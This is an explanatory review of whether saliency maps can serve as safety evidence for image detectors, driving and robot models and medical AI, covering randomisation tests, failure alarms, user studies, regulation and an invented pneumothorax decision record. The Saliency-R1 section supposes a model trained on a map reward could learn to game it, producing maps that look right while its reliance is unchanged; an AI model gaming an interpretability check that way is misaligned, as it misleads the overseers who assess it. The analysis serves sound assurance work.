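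The last step is to edit the frame. If the detector finds the pedestrian once the tester removes the van or brightens a dark coat, that is much stronger evidence of the cause than the saliency map. All of this requires knowing that the pedestrian was there, from a human label, another sensor or an accident report, so the probe can explain a recorded miss but can't warn of one in traffic.

### Randomisation tests on detectors

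Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, replaced detectors' weights with random values, as in the tests on classifiers. They tested guided backpropagation, Integrated Gradients and the SmoothGrad version of each on three detectors trained on COCO. They made separate saliency maps for the class and for box coordinates, such as the position of the left edge.

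They judged 15 randomly chosen detections by eye on six criteria, including whether the map of the random network looked like an edge detector, changed in texture or showed artefacts such as a checkerboard. The highest possible score, 7, meant that the map was very sensitive to the weights.

| Detector | Guided backpropagation | Guided backpropagation with SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad |
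|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD512 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The paper is inconsistent about the lowest scores. In the text, all the methods pass because the maps changed, but in the captions, Faster R-CNN fails with smoothed guided backpropagation. The scores fit the captions better. The random Faster R-CNN produced a checkerboard pattern, and the structural similarity between the maps stayed high.

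Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the result depends more on the detector than on the explanation method, and call EfficientDet-D0 the most interpretable of the three. The detector matters for guided backpropagation, for example, because EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLU units, so the method gives the plain gradient, which passed the test on classifiers. Calling EfficientDet-D0 the most interpretable goes too far, because a map can change with the weights and still mark the wrong pixels. Fifteen detections are also too few for a ranking. The test should therefore be repeated for each combination of detector and method, and Padmanabhan and colleagues recommend repeating it for each class of object as well.

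### Attended regions that don't affect the steering

*Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention* (Kim and Canny, 2017) reports an early deletion test on steering. The network predicts the steering angle from camera images and includes an attention layer that weights each cell of a 10 by 20 grid over the image. Adding this layer did not make steering less accurate. On one dataset, the average error was between 2.44 and 2.56 degrees with attention and 2.54 without.

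They grouped the strongly weighted areas into blobs, blacked out each blob in turn and measured whether the predictions got worse. On two of their driving datasets, 62 and 58 per cent of the blobs made no difference, and they removed these from the map. They don't regard this as a fault in the network, because the attention layer has to pass on anything that might matter, such as bushes where road signs often stand, and later layers decide whether it does. A passenger who saw the unfiltered map would still see many highlighted places that had no effect on the steering.

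The true share could be higher or lower, because the test uses black patches and covers one region at a time, both of which have the usual weaknesses. For example, if either lane marking alone is enough to keep the car in its lane, the test would discard both. Most of the driving was also on motorways in clear weather, where few objects should change the steering.

### Using maps as a failure alarm

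The strongest case for saliency maps in driving is as input to software that predicts failures, with no person needed to look at them. *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) trained a second network to predict the steering model's error, and the network did better with saliency maps than with camera images. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) used such maps to build an alarm that needs no examples of failure.

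ThirdEye computes a SmoothGrad map for each frame and reduces it to a single score. Stocco and colleagues tried three scores: the map's average brightness, its average change since the previous frame, and the error of a network trained on maps from normal driving when it reconstructs the map. They fitted a probability distribution to the scores from normal driving and set the alarm threshold at its 95th percentile. ThirdEye raises an alarm when the highest score in a one-second window exceeds this threshold.

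ThirdEye was tested in a driving simulator with DAVE-2, a steering network from Nvidia, at a constant 30 miles per hour. The tests included 349 failures, in which the car left the road. Some happened at night or in rain, snow or fog, conditions that were absent from the network's training data. Most happened in ordinary sunshine, with versions of the network that had deliberate training faults. Using the change between frames as its score, ThirdEye caught 98 per cent of failures three seconds ahead, when the car was about 40 metres from leaving the road.

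The comparison method was SelfOracle, from *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019). It checks whether the camera image looks unusual and ignores the steering network. SelfOracle caught 75 per cent of failures at three seconds. With the faulty networks, it caught 54 per cent of failures, while ThirdEye caught all of them. That makes sense, because SelfOracle would classify a sunny road as normal however badly the network was about to steer.

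#### Why a poor explanation can be a good signal

An alarm can use any number that is usually different before a failure. One based on the average brightness of each map caught 88 per cent of failures at three seconds. Average brightness contains no information about location, so randomly shuffling every map's pixels would make the maps worthless as explanations without affecting the alarm.

One plausible reason is that SmoothGrad measures how sensitive the steering angle is to small changes in the image, and this sensitivity changes when the network is uncertain or the scene is unfamiliar. ThirdEye's success is therefore evidence that the maps carry information about failure, but not that the highlighted pixels caused the steering.

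#### False alarms and the later re-test

The 98 per cent came with a precision of 44 per cent, so more than half of the alarms were false. Precision would be lower in normal driving, because failures are much rarer there than in the tests. A threshold at the 95th percentile flags 5 per cent of normal one-second windows, or 180 false alarms an hour. If the car failed once in 100 hours, the driver would get about 18,000 false alarms for each failure and would soon ignore the alarms.

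*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) re-tested ThirdEye in the same simulator on 265 failures. The paper matched the time windows to each recording's frame rate instead of assuming 15 frames a second. It also tested ensembles, which are groups of steering networks trained from different random starts that raise an alarm when the networks disagree. The table gives averages over one, two and three seconds before the failure.

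| Alarm | Failures caught, 2022 | Alarms correct, 2022 | Failures caught, 2024 | Alarms correct, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThirdEye | 99% | 44% | 88% | 24% |
| SelfOracle | 86% | 31% | 79% | 60% |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | – | – | 94% | 78% |

ThirdEye used the same threshold in both studies, so the threshold doesn't explain its drop. SelfOracle had a stricter one in 2024, which helps explain its higher precision. ThirdEye still caught 95 per cent of faulty networks' failures, against 57 per cent for SelfOracle, so the original finding about faulty networks partly held up. But the ensemble was better overall, and ThirdEye took 105 times as long to process an image. Both studies used one simple steering network in one simulator, and neither shows how well the alarm would work in city traffic.

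Newer monitors for more capable driving models read the model's internal state instead of using the map. In *SRP*, Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained such a monitor to predict failures two seconds ahead. The monitor's area under the ROC curve was 0.833, compared with 0.715 for a check on whether successive plans agree, and it added less than 3 per cent to the running time.

This doesn't establish that a monitor needs access to the model's internals. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, 2026) compared an internal monitor with one that used only the car's own motion, the driving command and the planned path. The simpler monitor predicted large planning errors better, with an area under the curve of 0.924 against 0.868. The two studies don't conflict, because their monitors predict different kinds of failure. Anyone who proposes a map-based alarm should show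 that it adds predictive value to a simple monitor like this one, which neither ThirdEye study tested.

### What passengers and drivers do with explanations

Research on people in automated vehicles has mostly tested verbal explanations and measured how people feel. In *Effects of Multimodal Explanations for Autonomous Driving* (2024), nearly all of the 41 participants named lack of trust as a reason for not adopting automated vehicles, and many wanted confirmation that the vehicle perceives its surroundings. A saliency map can seem to give this confirmation by highlighting a cyclist whom the planning software then ignores. All 20 participants in *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024) wanted the explanation before the manoeuvre.

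In *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman and Kirsh, 2024), 232 people took simulated drives with explanations that sometimes contained errors. The errors made participants less comfortable relying on the vehicle and lowered their rating of its driving, although the driving was the same with or without them. The effect was larger when the error was more severe or the situation more dangerous.

*A Transparency Paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result from 39 people in a virtual-reality simulator. Spoken explanations named what the vehicle had detected, which sometimes revealed mistakes such as a van taken for a bus. Passengers felt less safe and more anxious when the explanations revealed many mistakes than when they revealed few. Vague explanations could hide the same mistakes. A manufacturer that wants calm passengers therefore has a reason to reveal less,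 even though a safety driver may need to know about the mistakes.

Displays closer to a saliency map have had little testing. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) describes a study, partly on real roads, that used the windscreen to show passengers what the car perceived, what it attended to, or both. Explanations that adapted to the level of risk increased trust and perceived safety. The review also cites an experiment on warning times before a driver has to take over. Drivers with four seconds' warning reacted faster than those with seven but took over less well, and reading a saliency map would use up some of the warning time.

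The most dangerous case, a convincing map paired with bad driving, has the least evidence. None of these studies measured whether a computed saliency map stops drivers from taking over when they should. An experiment, which would have to run in a simulator, could use the four conditions from the medical trials (sound or faulty driving, with or without a map) and record when drivers take control.

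### Maps for robot policies

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "close the jar", and outputs movements for a robot arm. *Embodied Interpretability* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that such models often attend to the background, and that the arm follows a similar path even when the images are completely masked.

Their own maps measure changes in the movement. The software blurs random patches of the image and compares the resulting action $\hat{a}_k$ with the original action $a^*$. If $m_{k,i}$ is 0 when mask $k$ blurs patch $i$ and 1 otherwise, and $q$ is the share of patches that a mask blurs on average, the score of the patch is

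$$M_i = \frac{1}{Nq} \sum_{k=1}^{N} (1 - m_{k,i}) \, \lVert \hat{a}_k - a^* \rVert^2$$

Zhang and colleagues then calculate the nuisance ratio, which is the fraction of the highest-scoring patches that lie on things that should not matter, such as the wall, reflections or unrelated objects. They computed it for the robot model π0.5 on 41 simulated tasks, with five random seeds and 25 trials per task and seed. The ratio had a correlation of −0.77 with the success rate, so the model tended to fail more often when it responded more to irrelevant things.

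That result is promising for an assessor because it links a property of the maps to how well the robot performs, but it has some weaknesses. The figure is the strongest of five, one for each definition of "highest-scoring". Of the 41 tasks, 23 were new to the robot, and unfamiliarity could both lower success and scatter the map without one causing the other. The ratio also depends on someone labelling what is irrelevant. The study counts shadows as a nuisance, but a gripper's shadow can help show how far the gripper is from the table. A direct test would change the background and check whether the robot fails more often at tasks with a high ratio than at tasks with a low one.

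Each map takes 5.18 seconds to compute with 100 masks, while the robot takes 0.079 seconds to choose an action. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend the method only for offline analysis. They also caution that it can mislead when several movements would be equally good, because blurring a patch may switch the robot from one good movement to another.

### When the map becomes a training target

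Some developers now train models to produce sensible maps. *Guiding Attention in End-to-End Driving Models* (2024) penalized a driving model during training when its attention strayed from the important parts of the scene. In one of its examples, the models trained with and without the penalty both brake correctly for a pedestrian, but only the penalized model's map makes sense to a person. The better map does not show an assessor which model is safer in that scene.

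Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, applied the idea to vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. Their map adds up how much each image patch contributes directly to the words of the answer, by way of the model's written reasoning. People had drawn a box around the part of each image that mattered for the question. During reinforcement learning, the model earned a reward for correct answers, for the right format and for the share of the map inside the box:

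$$R = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{box}} M_i}{\sum_i M_i}$$

For a model with 7 billion parameters, the full training raised the share of the map inside the box from 19 to 30 per cent on test images. Training without the map reward raised it to 25 per cent.

There is some evidence that the reward changed more than the maps. The model scored 1.5 per cent higher across nine benchmarks than the version trained without the reward, and rewarding the map alone gave almost the same accuracy as the full reward. Accuracy would probably not have improved if the model had only learned to redraw its maps, but the improvement doesn't establish that the maps are faithful.

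Gong and colleagues ran deletion and insertion tests on an untrained base model with 3 billion parameters, and their maps did as well as or better than most alternatives. Training can make the map a less accurate account of what the model relies on, because the reward applies to the map and the map covers only direct contributions. Suppose a model decides whether a car should stop, and a billboard contributes 3 to the answer directly while the pedestrian contributes 1. With the box around the pedestrian, the reward is 0.25. An earlier layer could learn to copy the billboard's information into the patch where the pedestrian stands. The direct contributions would then be 0 from the billboard and 4 from the pedestrian's patch, and the reward would be 1, but covering the billboard would change the answer as much as before.

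Nothing indicates that Saliency-R1 learned this trick, but it could have, because transformers mix information between patches at every layer. The map could not reveal it. Gong and colleagues argue from earlier research that indirect contributions are small, but that research examined models that had not been rewarded for their maps.

After such training, a map inside the box shows only that the training met its target. An assessor needs a test that the training did not reward. The simplest is to compare how much the model's answer changes on new images when the inside of the box is covered and when an equal area outside it is covered. Running the same test before training would show whether the model came to rely more on the box. If a developer later rewards the model for passing this test, the improvement would at least be a change in behaviour, but only for that way of covering the image.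 The assessor would need to try others.

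## Deciding what a safety case may claim from a map

After running the checks, an assessor has to decide which conclusions the results justify. A safety case sets out that reasoning in writing. It starts with a claim about a stated use, such as "This detector is acceptably safe for moving urgent chest films up the reading queue", and divides it into smaller, testable claims. Each smaller claim needs evidence and a reason why the evidence supports it. A good case also lists its assumptions and the doubts that could overturn it.

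Safety cases that use saliency maps as evidence often don't explain why the maps support the claim. Suppose a manufacturer claims that its detector responds to signs of pneumothorax, and attaches forty maps with a red patch over the edge of the lung. The maps support the claim only if a red patch there means that the score depended on the edge of the lung. That is a separate claim about the saliency method, and the evidence for it comes from the randomisation, deletion and stability tests.

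How much a piece of evidence $E$ should change an assessor's mind depends on how much more often it turns up for a sound model than for a faulty one:

$$\frac{P(\text{sound} \mid E)}{P(\text{faulty} \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid \text{sound})}{P(E \mid \text{faulty})} \times \frac{P(\text{sound})}{P(\text{faulty})}$$

Suppose the assessor initially thinks a model has a 50 per cent chance of being sound. If reassuring maps appear for 90 per cent of sound models and 70 per cent of faulty ones, they raise that probability to only 56 per cent. If 95 per cent of sound models and 10 per cent of faulty ones pass a cue insertion test, a pass raises it from 50 to 90 per cent. A second set of maps adds nothing if it misleads on exactly the same models as the first, which is a real risk with methods as similar as LIME and Kernel SHAP.

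### "The model looks at the right thing"

The claim that a model "looks at" something needs rewording because nobody can measure it. A testable version for the pneumothorax detector would be that, on adult emergency films, covering the pocket of air lowers the score more than covering an equal area elsewhere. A tester can check this with three forward passes per film and no map. If the manufacturer cites maps instead, the maps must depend on the trained weights, beat a random ranking in the deletion test, and stay the same when the score and the reasons for it are unchanged. Overlap with a radiologist's outline cannot replace these tests.

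Even if the reworded claim is true, the detector may be wrong too often. Sensitivity and false alarm rates from hospitals that supplied no training data are better evidence of safety, especially with separate results for the patients on whom the model is most likely to fail. A safety case that includes those results may not need a claim about which parts of the image the model uses.

### "No spurious cue was found"

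The strength of this claim depends on how likely the search was to find a spurious cue if the model relied on one. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a model relies on a serious spurious cue. If the search would find 40 per cent of such cues, finding nothing lowers the chance to 20 per cent. If it would find 95 per cent of them, the chance falls to 2 per cent.

A manufacturer can estimate this detection rate by testing its own staff. Someone outside the team trains, say, twenty copies of the model with different planted cues, mixes them with sound copies, and asks the team to identify the faulty ones using its usual procedure. The exercise is expensive, and planted cues may be easier to spot than natural ones. Without this exercise, a safety case should list the cues that the team tested and the size of each effect. An assessor can check a claim such as "Pasting a chest drain onto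 400 films changed fewer than 2 per cent of the alerts". The evidence should come from controlled tests that insert and remove the cue, and from real patients with and without it.

### "The operator can catch errors"

Safety cases often count the operator as a second barrier. Suppose a detector misses 20 per cent of pneumothoraces and radiologists working alone miss 10 per cent. Multiplying the two gives a combined miss rate of 2 per cent, but this assumes that radiologists do as well on the films the detector misses as on any others. Those films may be harder to read, and the radiologists may be swayed by the detector's low score. If radiologists miss 40 per cent of those films, the combined miss rate is 8 per cent.

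The calculation should use a number from a reader trial that includes wrong predictions. To support a claim that the map helps, the trial also needs a group that sees the predictions without the map. The trial should resemble real working conditions, because automation bias may be worse when radiologists are tired or short-staffed, as Brady, Allen and colleagues point out in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (2024), a joint statement by five radiology societies. For a car or a robot, the operator must also have time to act. For a runtime monitor such as ThirdEye, the claim should be about the failures it catches and the false alarms it raises, not about the faithfulness of its maps.

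### What laws and standards ask for

The EU's AI Act requires output that people can interpret, but neither the Act nor the US guidance on medical devices requires a saliency map.

#### The EU AI Act

Article 13 of the Act requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers, such as hospitals, "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately" (European Commission consolidated text, July 2026). The instructions must state the accuracy the provider has tested and, when appropriate, the system's performance for specific groups of people. They need to describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable". A hospital can interpret a score of 0.93 without a map if it knows how often films with that score show the disease.

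Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people overseeing a system be able to notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and override it. The article mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what to take into account. Providers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much.

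Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard, since physicians trained in AI literacy still followed wrong advice. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Displaying a heat map is a design choice, so its effect on readers is worth testing in a trial, even though Article 14 does not explicitly require it.

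Oversight also does not excuse a provider from the other requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists accuracy, robustness, data governance and risk management among these requirements, and Article 14 is aimed particularly at risks that remain after the provider has met them. A provider therefore cannot substitute a radiologist with a saliency map for accuracy testing.

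Neither article applies yet, because the European Parliament and the Council postponed them in July 2026 with the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that is high-risk under the product laws in Annex I. A system already on the market by the relevant date must comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

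Medical devices belong to the second group. The law firm Gleiss Lutz reports in *Healthcare and Life Sciences* that Parliament and Council rejected a proposal to exempt them from most of the Act. A pending revision of the device rules could still change this. The Commission's proposal would make those rules the primary framework, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026).

For robots, the rules depend on the product. The Omnibus removed machinery from the products to which the Act's requirements apply directly, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. The Omnibus also narrowed the term "safety component" to systems intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. Software that only adds convenience no longer counts, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that a system still qualifies if its failure would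 endanger people.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them. The deployer must explain the role the AI system played and the main elements of the decision, and a heat map explains neither. The right covers only systems listed in Annex III, so it excludes a pneumothorax detector that is high-risk solely because it is a medical device.

It is unclear when this right starts to apply. Article 113 sets the dates for the whole Act, and its general date of 2 August 2026 covers Article 86. But the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk start only in December 2027, and it is hard to see how the right could work before then. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* does not mention Article 86.

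#### Guidance for medical devices in the United States

The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, addresses maps more directly, warning in draft guidance from January 2025 that explanation tools and visualisations could "significantly mislead users" unless manufacturers design them well and validate them for the people who will use them. The recommendations are not binding, but following them would in effect mean running a reader trial before showing users a map.

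Other parts of the draft support the checks in earlier sections. The FDA recommends evaluating performance across subgroups, fixing the study protocol before the study begins, and comparing the target with confidence interval limits rather than point estimates. It also notes that image classifiers may be sensitive to small shifts, changes in brightness and random noise, and that telling users about a significant clinical risk may not be enough to control it. A map that shows a detector's reliance on chest drains would therefore not make that reliance acceptable.

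The FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts have also published guiding principles, *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*. The regulators define explainability as the degree to which a person can understand how a device reached its output. They consider this information valuable when it is "available and easily understood". A map that fails the randomisation test does not provide this information, even if it is easy to read.

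#### Standards for vehicles and aircraft

Vehicle standards focus on the safety argument as a whole. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but its abilities fall short, for example when a detector fails to recognise a pedestrian in an unusual pose. Kuznietsov and colleagues explain that the standard requires quantitative acceptance criteria or validation targets for each hazard, but does not specify these for AI. A map cannot show that a system meets a numerical target for missed pedestrians, though it may help engineers find out why the detector missed one.

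ISO/PAS 8800, which was still in development at the time of their review, was published in December 2024. It is specific to AI in road vehicles and calls for an assurance argument backed by evidence. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is built around the safety case and leaves the choice of technical methods to the manufacturer. Under either standard, a manufacturer could include maps but would have to justify what the maps contribute.

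The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) pays more attention to explanations. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning distinguishes the explanations engineers and investigators need from those pilots and controllers need during operation. For both groups, the information should be understandable, reliable, relevant and timely enough to be useful. The applicant chooses the explanation method. Under the Digital Omnibus, future EU aviation rules on AI safety components must take into account the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 13 and 14.

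### Whether explanations should count as assurance

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued that clinicians should not rely on post-hoc explanations of individual cases. A heat map leaves the clinician to guess what the model found in the marked region, and people tend to guess that it found what they would have looked for. Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanations can help developers find faults, but for assurance they want thorough validation, as with drugs that doctors prescribe because trials show that they work, even when nobody fully understands how.

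Brady, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues similarly suggest that hard-to-explain models may need stronger evidence of performance, including tests at outside hospitals and a prospective evaluation in a setting like the one where they will be used.

Relying on validation is the soundest position for a safety claim, because validation measures the outcome that matters. But it covers only the conditions in the sample, so it can miss a cue that all the test hospitals share. Someone has to suspect the cue before anyone can collect films that would expose it, and maps have occasionally prompted that suspicion, as with the padding around the aeroplanes.

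Rudin objects to explaining black-box models at all. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), she points out that an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model, so a simpler one must be wrong somewhere. She proposes building models whose calculations people can follow.

One such model could score each patch of the film separately and average the results. If four patches score 6, 1, 0 and 1, the output is 2, and the first patch contributes three quarters of it. This map is exact, so it needs no faithfulness test, but it does not show whether the first patch scored 6 because of trapped air or because of a drain. The model also cannot compare the left lung with the right, which might make it somewhat less accurate.

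Rudin argues that interpretable models need not be less accurate. Her case is strongest for tables of meaningful measurements, such as age or blood pressure, and harder to make for raw pixels. In driving, Atakishiyev and colleagues describe a trade-off that the industry generally accepts: modular systems are easier to trace but accumulate errors from one module to the next, while end-to-end networks avoid this but are harder to explain. A hospital or carmaker should test an interpretable model when one exists, and if it performs as well, there is little reason to prefer the black box. The interpretable model would still need validation and a reader trial, since people can overtrust an exact explanation too.

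Atakishiyev and colleagues also argue that explanations contribute to safety analysis. Drawing on earlier work, they list weaknesses of machine learning in cars that testing alone may not resolve: the training data may omit dangerous situations, and a measured error rate may not hold in practice. Kuznietsov and colleagues call explainable AI a necessary element of trustworthy driving systems, but only one among many. They include monitoring and validation among its uses.

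These positions conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam accept maps for finding faults, and the defenders do not propose approving a car because of its maps. The remaining dispute is mainly about whether a reassuring map should count in a model's favour. It should count for very little, because false reassurance can let a faulty model go into use, while a false alarm only makes the developer run the model a few hundred more times.

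### An illustrative decision record

The detector in this record is imaginary and all the figures are invented. The manufacturer wants it to move adult emergency films with a possible pneumothorax up the reading queue, and to show radiologists the score and a Grad-CAM map for every film. Many of the positive training films come from patients who already had a chest drain. A detector that had learned to recognise drains would tend to miss untreated patients, the ones who need an urgent reading.

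The manufacturer has submitted forty maps that mark the edge of the lung. They cannot show whether the network is responding to the air between the lung and the chest wall or to the drain, which lies in the same space. Grad-CAM's grid has 7 by 7 cells for this network, so on a film 35 centimetres wide each cell is 5 centimetres across and can easily contain both.

The assessor has to decide whether the detector finds pneumothorax well enough for this use in patients without a drain, and what the safety case may claim from the maps. The assessor fixed the thresholds before seeing any results. Figures in brackets are 95 per cent intervals.

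| Check | Sample | Threshold for the interval | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of maps after randomising all weights (rank correlation) | 200 films, 5 seeds | Wholly below 0.2 | 0.08 (0.05 to 0.11) | Pass |
| Advantage over a random ranking in the deletion test | 300 films | Wholly above 0.05 | 0.12 (0.09 to 0.15) | Pass |
| Similarity of maps after slight noise (rank correlation) | 300 films whose scores and occlusion results stayed the same | Wholly above 0.8 | 0.91 (0.89 to 0.93) | Pass |
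| New alerts after pasting in a drain | 400 films with no drain, pneumothorax or alert | Wholly below 5% | 62 films, 15.5% (12 to 19) | Fail |
| Alerts lost after painting over the drain | 200 films with a drain, pneumothorax and alert | Wholly below 5% | 44 films, 22% (17 to 28) | Fail |
| Sensitivity in patients without a drain | 300 pneumothoraces from two other hospitals | Wholly above 80% | 216 found, 72% (67 to 77) | Fail |
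| False alarms in patients without a drain | 1,000 films without pneumothorax from the same hospitals | Wholly below 10% | 70 films, 7% (6 to 9) | Pass |
| Change in readers' accuracy on missed pneumothoraces when they see the map | 400 readings with the map, 400 without | Wholly above −5 points | −4 points (−11 to 3) | Unresolved |

The controls for the two drain edits stayed below the 5 per cent threshold. Pasting in a heart monitor lead of similar size caused 6 new alerts in the 400 films, and painting over an equal strip elsewhere removed 2 of the 200 alerts. The detector therefore responds to drains specifically. It must also use other signs, because it kept 78 per cent of its alerts when the drains were painted over.

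Smaller pneumothoraces could also explain the lower sensitivity in patients without drains. The cause matters to the developer who has to fix the problem, but it does not change the decision, because the detector misses too many of these patients either way. The overall sensitivity would not have shown this problem. At the same two hospitals, the detector found 188 of 200 pneumothoraces in patients with drains, which brings its overall sensitivity to 81 per cent, just above the target.

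The assessor allows two claims. The first is that, for this version of the network and films like these, the Grad-CAM maps depend on the trained weights and mark regions that affect the score more than random regions do. Developers may therefore use the maps to look for further cues. The second is that chest drains affect the detector's output.

The assessor does not accept the claims that the detector responds to pneumothorax independently of drains, that it is safe for prioritising patients without a drain, or that the maps help radiologists catch cases the detector misses. The detector does not go into use. The three passes at the top of the table do not change this decision, because they concern the maps.

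If the detector were retrained, the assessor would reopen the decision and repeat every row, since the old maps describe a different network. The sensitivity test would need new films, because the developer has seen the results on the old ones and could adjust the model to suit them. It would also need more films, since a detector with a true sensitivity of 85 per cent would pass only about six times in ten with 300 films, but nearly nine times in ten with 600. The manufacturer would need roughly 1,550 readings in each condition for an 80 per cent chance of showing that the map does no harm, assuming that the map has no effect and that the readings are independent.

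If a later version is approved, the hospital should keep auditing its sensitivity in patients without drains. The hospital would reopen the decision if that sensitivity fell below 80 per cent, or if there were a new type of drain, a new X-ray machine or a change to how the software draws the map.
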